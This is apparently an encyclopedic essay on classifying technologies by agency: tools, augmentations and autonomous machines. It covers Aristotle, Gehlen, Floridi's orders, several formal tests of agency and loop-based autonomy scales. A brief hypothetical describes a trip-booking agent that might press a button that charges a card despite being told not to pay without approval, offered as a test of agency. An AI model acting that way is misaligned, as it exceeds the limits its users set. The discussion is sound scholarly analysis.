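# Tools, human augmentation and autonomous machines: classifying technologies by agency

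## Three kinds of technology and why they are separated

Philosophers of technology, and more recently policymakers, sort devices by who or what acts when someone uses them. The usual classes are tools, human augmentation and autonomous machines. A tool, such as a hammer, is a passive implement that a person acts with. An augmentation, such as an implant, becomes part of the person who acts. An autonomous machine acts by itself towards an end that a person gave it. The distinction is much older than any autonomous machine, and people have drawn it partly to understand what technology is and partly to decide who should be held responsible when it does damage.

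"Agency" here means the capacity to act towards goals. It does not imply consciousness or moral agency, in the sense of being open to blame.

A *tool* is a device that works towards a goal only when a person directs it. *Human augmentation* is technology that adds to what a person can do because she wears it, carries it inside her body, absorbs it or couples it closely to her thinking or movement. An *autonomous machine* is an artificial system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The three differ in who sets the goal, who guides each step and where the action takes place.

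| Device | Who sets the goal? | Who guides each step? | Where does the acting happen? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand axe | The person holding it | The same person, blow by blow | In her arm and hand, through an object she can put down | Tool |
| Cochlear implant | The wearer, who wants to hear | The device turns sound into nerve signals; the wearer listens and responds | In the wearer, as part of her hearing | Human augmentation |
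| Driverless car | The passenger, who names a destination | The car's software | In the machine, out on the road | Autonomous machine |

The question of who sets the goal separates these devices least, since a person sets the overall goal in every row. They differ in who sets the intermediate goals. In a self-driving car, the passenger chooses the destination and the software sets intermediate goals such as changing lanes or waiting for a cyclist, whereas a person using an axe sets all of the goals.

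Asking who guides each step separates the axe from the car, but that question alone would group the implant with the car, because nobody directs the conversion of sound into signals moment by moment, just as nobody directs their own inner ears. The implant belongs in a separate category because its output goes to a person, who then acts. Augmentation doesn't require surgery. The *extenders* described by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold are external aids so closely coupled to someone's thinking that the benefit disappears when the aid is removed.

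### Instruments that could do their own work

Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, contains an early version of the distinction in its discussion of the household, and in particular of slavery. He argues that every art needs instruments, some lifeless and some living. A ship's pilot, for example, has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. A servant is also an instrument, one that ranks above all the others. In a remark that later writers on automation often repeat, Aristotle says that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He takes his examples of such instruments from myth, citing the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus that walked into the assembly of the gods by themselves.

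Aristotle presents self-working instruments as a hypothetical. Shuttles don't weave by themselves, so in his view the household needs people to work them. But he already divides instruments by whether someone must guide them, and he notes that a self-working instrument might act by "obeying or anticipating" someone's will, which would require quite different abilities. He also assumes that whether instruments need guidance matters to how a society arranges its labour.

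Aristotle does not keep these categories separate, though. He calls the slave an instrument, yet one that guides its own work, and a little later he describes the slave as part of the master, "a living but separated part of his bodily frame". He thus treats the same person as a tool, a self-mover and an extension of somebody else's body. The slave clearly guided each step of the work, but Aristotle could disregard this because he classified by usefulness to the owner.

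### Energy and guidance

Carl Mitcham and Robert Mackey's encyclopedia article *Tools and Machines* makes the distinction easier to apply. The Greek and Latin words for "machine" originally named one kind of tool, a device for lifting heavy weights. Classical mechanics recognised six of these, including the lever, the pulley and the screw. All six turn a small force over a long distance into a large force over a short one, and the person still supplies all the input. On Mitcham and Mackey's account, tools in general need both energy and guidance directly from a person, as a bicycle does when its rider pedals and steers. A machine in the modern sense, such as a car, needs only guidance.

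Mitcham and Mackey conclude from this that someone using a machine has a duty to think harder about what is going on than someone using a tool, because machines give people more power for less effort. It is plausible that drivers have a greater duty of this kind than cyclists, but the reason seems to be that cars are more powerful, not that drivers don't have to pedal. An electric toothbrush also supplies energy that its user would otherwise have to provide, yet it requires no more forethought than a manual one.

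Their machine is not yet autonomous. An ordinary car needs a driver to direct it, so by the definition above it is still a tool, though a powered one. An autonomous machine must also guide itself. The German engineer Hermann Schmidt described this step in the 1950s, in a passage that the philosopher Arnold Gehlen quotes at length in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957). Schmidt wrote that with a tool, a person supplies both the physical force and the mental effort. With a powered machine, technology supplies the force. An automaton makes the mental effort unnecessary too, and achieves its purpose without any human contribution of body or mind, although people still set that purpose.

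Gehlen explains how a device can take over guidance. An ordinary car responds to commands from outside, whereas a water heater with a built-in thermometer responds to the results of its own activity, switching the current on or off according to the water's temperature. Gehlen thought human action followed the same kind of loop, in which a person plans a movement, makes it, feels whether it succeeded and corrects it. He therefore judged in 1957 that a car that steered itself and relieved its driver was technically conceivable. He wrote that the two loops share a form but that their elements differ fundamentally, and he rejected the idea that regulators had shown life to be mechanical. His position is close to the thin sense of agency, in which a machine can act towards a goal and have no inner life.

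Feedback alone is a weak criterion, since even the water heater meets it. In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) proposes a different line, dividing the history of technology into five stages: extensions of the limbs, simple mechanisms such as the lever, machines with their own source of power, machines with built-in logic, and systems based on artificial neural networks. Conscious machines would be a hypothetical sixth. An industrial robot belongs among the machines with built-in logic. It can run with nobody present, but engineers planned every movement beforehand, so Vacura counts it as a tool that works alone. Designers train a neural network for a purpose, but they can neither fully predict its behaviour nor reconstruct why it produced a given output. Vacura compares such a system to a trained dog, which is a tool in that it serves human ends, but keeps a degree of independence.

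The definition of an autonomous machine includes the word "selects" to exclude robots that repeat a fixed sequence, because a person selected all of their actions in advance. Unpredictability is a less reliable test of selection than Vacura suggests. A lottery machine is unpredictable but pursues no goal. A chess program built entirely from explicit rules can choose moves that its programmers never foresaw, although it would fall among his older, supposedly predictable systems.

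### Replacing, strengthening and relieving the body

Energy and guidance do not help classify the cochlear implant, because they concern what a person puts into a device, not where the device sits. Gehlen has a second scheme, which starts from the body. He argues that humans lack specialised organs and reliable instincts, so they survive by altering their surroundings. Some techniques, such as weapons and fire used for warmth, *replace* organs that people lack. Others *strengthen* organs that people have. A stone in the hand hits harder than a fist, and the microscope and the telephone similarly strengthen the eye and the ear. Still others *relieve* the body of work, as a wheeled cart does by making dragging unnecessary.

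These are functions, and one device can perform several of them. Gehlen's example is the aeroplane, which replaces the wings people lack, outperforms any flying animal and spares its passengers all exertion. An aeroplane is hardly part of anyone's body, so his scheme alone can't identify augmentation.

Torres (2010), in *(Post)Human-Technology Relations*, reworks the scheme into extension, substitution and enhancement, and adds a more useful distinction between technology that is a means of changing a person and technology that becomes part of the person, materially or functionally. Nail clippers, plastic surgery and (in principle) germline edits change a body without leaving any technology in it, whereas a prosthesis becomes part of the person. Torres then shows how the three categories overlap. An artificial leg that works exactly as well as a natural one is only a substitution. An implant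 that replaced the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, and gave its owner a better memory than normal would be both a substitution and an enhancement. A bicycle extends the body and enhances its ability to move.

Enhancement means raising someone's capacities above their own level or the normal one, whether or not a device stays in place, so it differs from augmentation. A genetic change could do this without leaving a device. A merely adequate prosthetic leg adds to what its wearer can do while she wears it, but it does not take her past the normal level.

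Mitcham and Mackey use the bicycle to illustrate a tool, while Torres counts it as an extension of the body. The apparent conflict comes from the word "extension", which Brey (2000) examines closely in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*. He rejects the theory, which he finds in the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, that every artefact amplifies something a human organ already does. His counterexample is electric lighting, since no human faculty gives off even a modest amount of light. This objection does not apply to Gehlen, whose idea of replacement covers powers that people never had. Brey's own, broader thesis is that people start out with only their bodily and mental faculties as means to realise their intentions, and that all artefacts add to those means.

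If Brey is right, a hammer extends its user just as an implant does, so augmentation must be distinguished by how closely the technology is connected to its user. Torres reports a distinction of this kind from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, for whom glasses mediate perception but a cochlear implant merges physically with its wearer. By that standard a bicycle is a tool, because its rider can get off it. We need finer tests than physical merger for intermediate cases, such as a blind man's cane that he no longer notices as an object.

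### Floridi's three orders

In *Technology's In-Betweeness*, Luciano Floridi (2013) proposes a classification that doesn't match the three classes, although it looks as if it should. He starts by observing that a technology always stands between a user and whatever invites or enables the use, which he calls the *affordance*, admitting that he is stretching the term. For example, a hat stands between a person (the user) and the sunshine (the affordance).

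A first-order technology stands between a human user and nature. Floridi's model case is the axe, which stands between a person and the wood. First-order technologies can be sophisticated, and he includes the assault rifle, which stands between one person and another.

A second-order technology stands between a human user and another technology. A screwdriver, for example, stands between a person and a screw, which is itself a technology for holding two pieces of wood together. Such technologies depend on each other, since screws are useless without screwdrivers, keys need locks and cars need roads. Floridi connects second-order technologies with specialisation and more complex societies. The most important of them is the engine, which supplies energy to other technologies.

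With third-order technologies, the user is also a technology. Floridi's example is high-frequency trading, in which computers scan many markets at once, place millions of orders a second and adapt their strategies within milliseconds, too fast for any human trader to take part. In 2013 he put its share of US equity trading at three quarters by volume. Driverless cars are also third-order technologies. People are no longer "in the loop" as users. At most they are "on the loop", and otherwise they are outside it, as beneficiaries who may not know that the system exists.

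An axe and a screwdriver are both tools, but the axe is first-order and the screwdriver is second-order. Floridi himself warns against treating "tool" as another name for first-order technology. The orders classify a device by what is on either side of it, whereas the three classes depend on who does the acting. Both devices are tools because a person directs every blow of the axe and every turn of the screwdriver.

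Third-order technologies in Floridi's scheme are not all autonomous machines either. Scissors held by a factory robot are third-order, but the robot does the acting, and the scissors are as inert as they were in a gardener's hand. Augmentation also does not correspond to a single order. A cochlear implant might count as first-order when its wearer listens to the rain and second-order when she listens to a radio.

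Floridi accepts that the order of a clock, a pair of scissors or a computer depends on context, and he thinks this only calls for care. That seems fair, as long as it is clear that the scheme sorts devices in particular uses. His claim that the scheme is complete, because any longer chain of technologies breaks down into sets of three, is harder to accept. Users can be human or technological, and affordances can be natural or technological, which makes four combinations, but he numbers only three. He leaves out a technology that uses another technology on nature. His own example of self-assembling printers that might build a colony out of lunar resources appears to be such a case. If the real user is instead whoever sent the printers to the Moon, it is unclear why the trader who switches on a trading algorithm is not its user too.

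Still, the orders show how far a society has come to depend on chains of devices that contain no human user. Sorting devices one by one into the three classes would not reveal this.

### What the sorting is for

Some motives for keeping the classes apart are social. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans all machines, on the theory that a "race" of them might one day replace humankind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* treats the book as a turning point in attitudes to technology. The social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) offers an explanation for this kind of fear in *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II* (2001). He works in a tradition, going back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that connects what people fear with how their society is organised. A system that makes enough decisions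 by itself blurs the boundary between tool and agent, and he argues that social fears often rest on this kind of blurring. In the companion article he had called the idea of an AI takeover a myth, but insisted that the accountability of AI systems raised real problems.

In *Just an Artifact*, Joanna Bryson and a co-author trace exaggerated fears of AI and exaggerated hopes for it to a general confusion about human nature and the role of ethics. They grant that computers can magnify people's mistakes, but point out that levers, pulleys and organised government can too.

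Explaining where a fear comes from doesn't settle whether it is justified. People may be uneasy simply because a device doesn't fit their mental categories, or because it has started doing things that tools do not do, in which case their confusion about categories is a symptom of a real change. Perri 6's argument is a reason to check which has happened, and that requires definitions that do not depend on how alarming the device seems.

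The three devices from the table illustrate the practical uses. The likely causes of harm from an axe are a careless or malicious user and a loose head. A cochlear implant may fail inside a person who cannot put it down and who may have arranged her life around it. A driverless car may make a bad choice on the road with nobody at the wheel, and perhaps every car running the same software will make the same choice. These risks call for different safeguards. Training and a sound handle prevent much of the harm from an axe. An implant patient needs informed consent and a manufacturer who will still support the device in twenty years. A driverless car needs testing before release, limits on where it may go and some means of stopping it.

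The kind of technology also affects who is responsible for harm. After an injury with an axe, the obvious person to question is whoever swung it. The passenger in a driverless car only chose a destination, so an investigator who treats the car as an ordinary tool will look for a nonexistent driver instead of questioning the people who built the car, operated it or approved it for the road.

The classification also matters for how institutions divide work between people and machines. Around 1960, the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart argued for computers that would work closely with human thinkers. Institutions planning for such computers need to teach people to work with them and let those people make the decisions. If they are planning for a machine like Aristotle's self-moving shuttle, they also face the question of what will happen to the weavers. Aristotle did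 not have to answer it because he did not expect such a shuttle to be built.

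## Deciding whether a system is an agent

An autonomous machine selects actions towards a goal, so anyone classifying a system as one must first decide whether it is an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results even for a thermostat. Some disputes begin before anyone applies a test, because people may be using the same name for different things.

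### Choosing what to classify

The *unit of classification* is the thing someone is classifying, which may be a component, a product, a particular deployment, or a person and device together. The choice of unit matters a great deal for language models, the programs that underlie chatbots.

A language model is a file of numbers, a component that does nothing until another program runs it to turn text into more text. In a chat product, a person types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it, so the product is a tool. But a company can connect the same model to a web browser, an email account and a payment card, and instruct the resulting system to arrange a business trip. A controlling program runs the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This system searches for flights, compares them and books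 one without a person choosing each step. It is therefore an autonomous machine, even though it uses the same model as the chat product.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) uses "agent" in this practical sense, to mean a language model with access to tools such as external services or other software. The tools determine what the agent can do and what it can observe. Miehling and colleagues argue that groups of fairly simple agents, interacting with people and their surroundings, can have abilities that no single member has. Developers who examine one model at a time will therefore underestimate the capabilities and risks of the whole system.

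Developers also increasingly train models for this kind of use. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework for models that use tools over many rounds. It treats each step of interaction as the basic unit of learning, rather than treating the whole exchange as one growing string of text. "Text generator" may be an accurate description of such a model but not of the system in which it is deployed.

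### Levels of abstraction

Even after people agree on the unit, they may observe different things about it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) base their account of agency on this fact. They define a *level of abstraction* as a set of observables, meaning the features of a system that an observer chooses to record. A mechanic might record the wear on a car's engine, while an insurer records the car's market value. Both descriptions can be correct, but a question about the car may have an answer at only one level.

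Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it meets three criteria. *Interactivity* means it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. *Autonomy* means it can also change its state without a stimulus. This is narrower than the usual sense, which concerns how far a system is set to operate without human involvement. *Adaptability* means it can change the rules by which its state changes, so that an observer could describe it as learning from experience.

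Their example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves, and the operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace played. After a draw, the operator doubles those beads, and after a win, quadruples them. Over many games the losing moves disappear from the boxes, and Menace stops losing.

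Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make choices that the opponent's move doesn't determine, but cannot see it learn. At that level Menace is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that Menace always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead and then adjust the beads according to the result. The apparent change of rules was only a change in the number of beads, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

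This last step is hard to accept because it implies that a learning program stops being an agent when its user reads the code, although the program does what it did before. The same reasoning would cast doubt on human agency if neuroscientists ever described a brain completely. Floridi and Sanders are right that observers need to say what they are observing, but it seems better to treat the beads as explaining how Menace learns at the level of the tournament than as showing that it only appears to learn.

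### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. From the *design stance*, she assumes that it will work as its designer intended. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent, asks what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, something is an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it.

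A thrown stone doesn't qualify as an agent. Newtonian physics predicts its parabolic path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works at all. Saying that a thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature is about as simple as saying that it wants to keep the room near that temperature.

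*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network, which proposes moves, can play well without searching ahead, just by reacting to the current position. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a lot about how it plays.

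### Calculating the probability of agency

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. On one, the system is a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs. On the other, it is an *agent*, which chooses outputs that serve some goal. Call the observed behaviour B. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

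P(agent | B) = P(B | agent) × P(agent) / [P(B | agent) × P(agent) + P(B | device) × P(device)]

Orseau and colleagues assume that every system is one or the other and give each possibility a starting probability of one half. The halves cancel. If Mg is the probability that the agent model gives to the behaviour, and Md the probability that the device model gives to it, the result is

P(agent | B) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

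Mg is an average over many possible goals, and Md is an average over many possible rules of reaction. The averaging matters because an observer who chose a goal or rule after seeing the behaviour could always find one that fitted it perfectly.

They test the method in a *grid world*, a simulated board on which an object moves up, down, left or right. The board has four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. To see how the calculation works, suppose the object last moved up, and one balloon is five cells above it and six to its right, with no walls between them. The object moves up five times and then right five times, through empty cells, and ends up beside the balloon.

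The agent model gives this path a probability made up of three factors:

- The factor 1/4 is the chance, before anyone sees the object move, that this balloon is the goal and not one of the other three.
- The factor 1/32 comes from the first five moves. While the balloon is both above the object and to its right, going up and going right are equally good, so a rational agent picks either with probability 1/2. Five such choices give (1/2)^5. On the last five moves only going right brings the object closer, so a rational agent has no choice to make and the factor is 1.
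- The factor 1/11 allows for mistakes. If an agent errs with probability ε on each move, it makes ten good moves in a row with probability (1 − ε)^10. The observer doesn't know ε and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of (1 − ε)^10 over that range is 1/11.

Their product is 1/1,408, or about 0.00071. The true value of Mg is at least this high, since the other three balloons also give the path some probability.

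A device in this world reacts only to what is in the cell ahead and to the direction of its last move, so the device model does not use the balloon's position. The model starts by giving all four moves equal probability in each situation, then updates those probabilities as it records which moves follow. If a move has followed a situation k times out of n, its probability the next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4).

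The path contains two situations. The object faces an empty cell after moving up on six occasions, and it goes up on five of them and then right. The probability of that sequence is

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 1/9 = 1/504

It faces an empty cell after moving right on four occasions, and goes right every time:

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35

Md is the product of the two, 1/17,640 or about 0.000057. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore at least 0.00071 / (0.00071 + 0.000057), or about 0.93. Much of this result comes from the turn. A device that has gone up five times in the same situation is unlikely to go right on the sixth, so the turn has a probability of only 1/9 in the model. An agent that wants the balloon would turn at exactly that point, because another move up would take it too far.

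The results of Orseau and colleagues' trials mostly match intuition. Their method classified an object that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It also classified as an agent an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was hard to reach and an object without a goal was unlikely to get there even by a clumsy route. An object that headed for one balloon and then went to another looked like a device until they allowed agents to change goals. An object that moved at random for 100 steps had a 0.92 probability of being a device, though neither model fit its movement well.

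### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that this compression-based test may mistake an accident for agency because it considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it.

In the grid world, a puck might slide ten cells to the right along a row, towards a balloon eleven cells from where it started. Only one move is best at each step, so Mg is at least 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The device model gives the slide a probability of 1/286. The puck is therefore classified as an agent with a probability of at least 0.87, although it would have slid the same way if the balloon had been somewhere else. An observer who knew about pucks could avoid the mistake by giving more initial weight to devices that keep moving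 in a straight line. Orseau and colleagues allow for such background knowledge, but the observer would then be relying on it rather than on the puck's behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues propose a different test, under which an agent is a system that would change its *policy*, the rule that links its situation to its actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. Their example is a mouse between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75. If it heads right, it therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese would start heading left. It would also change direction if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the opposite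 side. The rock in the pipe would not change its behavior if someone widened the pipe.

The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, in secret, and the mouse goes right as usual, we learn nothing about whether it is an agent.

Further experiments can reveal what an agent wants. The mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether the mouse reaches the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, changes to the ice will no longer affect its policy. But an agent responds to changes in how it can obtain a goal even when the goal has no further effects. Kenton and colleagues use this difference in an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals from experimental results. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, but it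 fails in some cases outside them. For instance, it merges a person and a robot into a single agent when they share exactly the same goal.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent on this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the policy is usually fixed once training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

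Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, regardless of how the system was created. The beliefs must change with each new input as Bayes' theorem requires, and the system's actions must be the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs. The beliefs don't have to be true, which seems right, since people with false beliefs are agents too. But applying the test requires complete knowledge of the system's workings, and a system must reason exactly to pass. Biehl and Virgo present the test as one precise example of a definition and do not claim that it describes living agents realistically.

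### Goals of its own

None of these tests requires the goal to belong to the system in any deep sense. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that most definitions of agency are too loose, and adds such a requirement. It sets three conditions for agency. *Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary. *Asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its activity and is not merely driven by its environment. *Normativity* means that the system regulates this activity by its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet.

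Barandiaran and colleagues take a living cell as their model. A cell makes and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It takes in nutrients and expels waste, and if it does these things badly it dies. Its norms therefore come from what it needs to continue existing. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple precursors of cells could be agents in this sense, and they don't restrict agency to living things. Barandiaran (2025) restates the view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, tracing the same kind of organisation from protocells to human autonomy.

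The condition captures a real difference between a cell and a thermostat. Somebody chose the temperature that counts as success for the thermostat, and a cold room does it no harm. But the condition is too strict for classifying technologies. It would exclude even a driverless car, which gains nothing by reaching its destination. People have reason to worry about what such a machine might do on the way there, whether or not it has a stake in the outcome.

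### A thermostat and a language-model agent

The tests give these results for an ordinary thermostat and for the system that books business trips. The results for the booking system are predictions, because its behaviour would depend on the model and on how the company had set it up.

| Test | Thermostat | Language-model agent that books trips |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of abstraction (Floridi and Sanders) | No: it responds to the temperature but doesn't change its own rules | Yes, for an observer who sees its behaviour change with experience; no, for one who sees fixed code and weights |
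| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Borderline | Yes |
| Probability of agency (Orseau and colleagues) | Close to one half | Close to one |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | No by itself; yes with its design process | Probably yes, if it changes its plan when it learns that its actions have new effects |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Probably no |

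The causal test needs the most care with the booking system. Its weights are fixed, and Kenton and colleagues would not usually count a trained policy with fixed weights as an agent. But a language model can take in new information as text. Suppose the airline's website changes so that a button marked "reserve" now charges the card at once, and a notice on the page explains this. If the system was told not to pay without approval and therefore stops using the button, it has changed its behaviour because its actions would have different effects. People easily respond to information in the same way, which Kenton and colleagues give as a reason why their method reliably classifies humans as agents. If the system reads the notice and presses the button anyway, that counts against its being an agent with respect to this goal. A tester can run this experiment instead of arguing about what the system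 is "really" doing.

The tests conflict most clearly over AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues treat it as strongly agent-like because its goal explains its moves so simply. The network alone would fail the causal test. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would keep playing to surround territory until it was retrained. An opponent should adopt the intentional stance, but anyone who wants to know whether the network will cope with a change of rules should rely on the causal test.

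Building on the causal test, Miehling and colleagues define *functional agency* by three abilities, each of which comes in degrees. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when those relationships change. A thermostat falls outside the definition because it cannot adapt. They rate a language model without tools below a driverless car, because the language model adapts to context but represents only correlations, while the car models the effects of steering and braking. They rank humans highest because humans can imagine what would have happened otherwise and revise how they learn. A language model with tools that let it try an action and observe the result may well deserve a higher rating than one without them.

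The causal test seems the best of these for sorting technologies. It excludes the thermostat and the puck, it requires no view about consciousness or life, and people can carry it out. However, it doesn't show how much of the work a system does without human involvement. A booking system that must ask permission before every click could pass the test as easily as one that runs unattended.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

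These results have repeatedly depended on the observer's choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They adapt the account of Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and claim that applying any of them requires a prior commitment. They call the set of these commitments a *reference frame*.

An observer must first decide where the system's boundary lies. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, who pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, an engineer can draw the boundary of a learning program around a whole neural network or around its last few layers, and this choice may change important properties of the agent.

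The second condition is that the system be the source of its actions. The causal test could determine whether it is, but the results depend on which variables the experimenter includes, as Kenton and colleagues accept. If the model leaves out the true goal, for example, their algorithm will label the causes of that goal as goals.

The condition that the system have a goal is the hardest to apply, because an observer can find a goal for anything. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if a program gets the same reward whatever it does, any behaviour is optimal for it, so behaviour alone can never rule out that the program is perfectly pursuing an empty goal. To dismiss the rock's goal as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle,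 such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

Lastly, the system must adapt. A fixed rule that links situations to actions is adaptive if adapting means changing the output with the input, but not if it means changing the rule itself. The same ambiguity made Menace an agent to one observer and not to another. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame too. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work.

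Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on a frame of reference is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they also claim. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, and the purpose of speed limits makes the road the relevant one. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency, but a purpose can still determine which frame is relevant. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. Floridi and Sanders's approach has a similar safeguard against arbitrary choices, because observers can compare levels of abstraction and judge some better suited to a task than others.

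People can still be wrong within a chosen frame. In the grid world calculation, the object's path favours agency over the device explanation by about 12.5 to 1. An observer who started out thinking that agents and devices were equally common would put the probability of agency at about 0.93, while one who thought devices were twenty times as common would put it at about 0.39. They reach different conclusions because they began with different assumptions, but they agree that the path is evidence of agency and on how strong that evidence is. An observer who thought the path favoured the device explanation would be mistaken.

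A badly chosen frame can also lead to false predictions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common type of learning program that has two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor only chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic only predicts rewards. An analyst who treats the critic as the sole agent may wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the world. Treating the two parts as one agent leads to the correct conclusion that together they steer the world towards rewards. Someone assessing the program's safety therefore has a reason to prefer a frame that includes both parts.

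Anyone who claims that a system is or isn't an agent should specify the unit being classified, the observations behind the claim and its purpose. A booking service can be an agent even if the model it uses is not, so a company that shows only that the model is not an agent has not shown whether the service it sells is one.

### Agency and moral agency

A system can pass all of these tests without being a moral agent, meaning one that can be blamed for its actions. According to *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, only an agent can be a moral agent, but moral agency also involves being accountable for one's behaviour under moral standards. The mouse that changes direction to get the cheese is an agent, but nobody blames it for taking the cheese.

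Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" differently, which has caused some confusion. For them, a moral agent is any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two carers in a hospital, one of whom cures a patient while the other kills one. Both respond to the patient's condition, make choices and learn from earlier cases. One is human and the other artificial, but an observer who sees only this can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. They suggest defining a threshold on what the observer can see, and calling an agent good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A program that sets drug doses might count as good if it never exceeded a safe limit.

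They call this "mind-less morality" and separate it from responsibility, so they do not claim that the artificial carer deserves blame. Their proposal usefully lets people condemn what a system does, and change it or switch it off, without first settling whether it has a mind. But people could do the same by calling its actions harmful, and "moral agent" strongly suggests someone who can be guilty. *Levels of abstraction and morality* makes a more basic objection, denying that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough to make a system a moral agent.

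Another reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), uses Floridi and Sanders's own method to show differences between computers and human moral agents. An observer who records only what the two carers do will find them alike, partly because the chosen level leaves out anything that might distinguish them. The paper also considers whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Evidence that the program is an agent can't settle this, because a program might adapt skilfully to the consequences of its actions without grasping why some of them are wrong, and its designer may have been careless in releasing it whether or not it is an agent.

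## Grading how far a machine acts on its own

A company deciding whether to give a booking system a payment card needs to know how autonomous the system is, as well as whether it is an agent. A person can catch a wrong booking in advance if the system asks before every click, but may only learn of the mistake from a bank statement if it runs unattended. Autonomy comes in degrees, and people have proposed several scales for it.

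The simplest scale has three positions. With a human *in the loop*, the system suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts with no human involvement. The OECD uses these definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces them along with an even lower grade for systems that only make recommendations.

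A traveller is in the loop if a booking system shows her a fare and waits for her to accept it. If the system reserves the seat and gives her ten minutes to cancel, she is on the loop. If it pays immediately and adds the flight to her calendar, she is out of the loop. Being on the loop only helps if the person has time to react, so nobody can usefully supervise individual orders in high-frequency trading.

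The same system might need approval for payments and none for searches, so these positions describe single actions better than whole systems.

### Who does the driving

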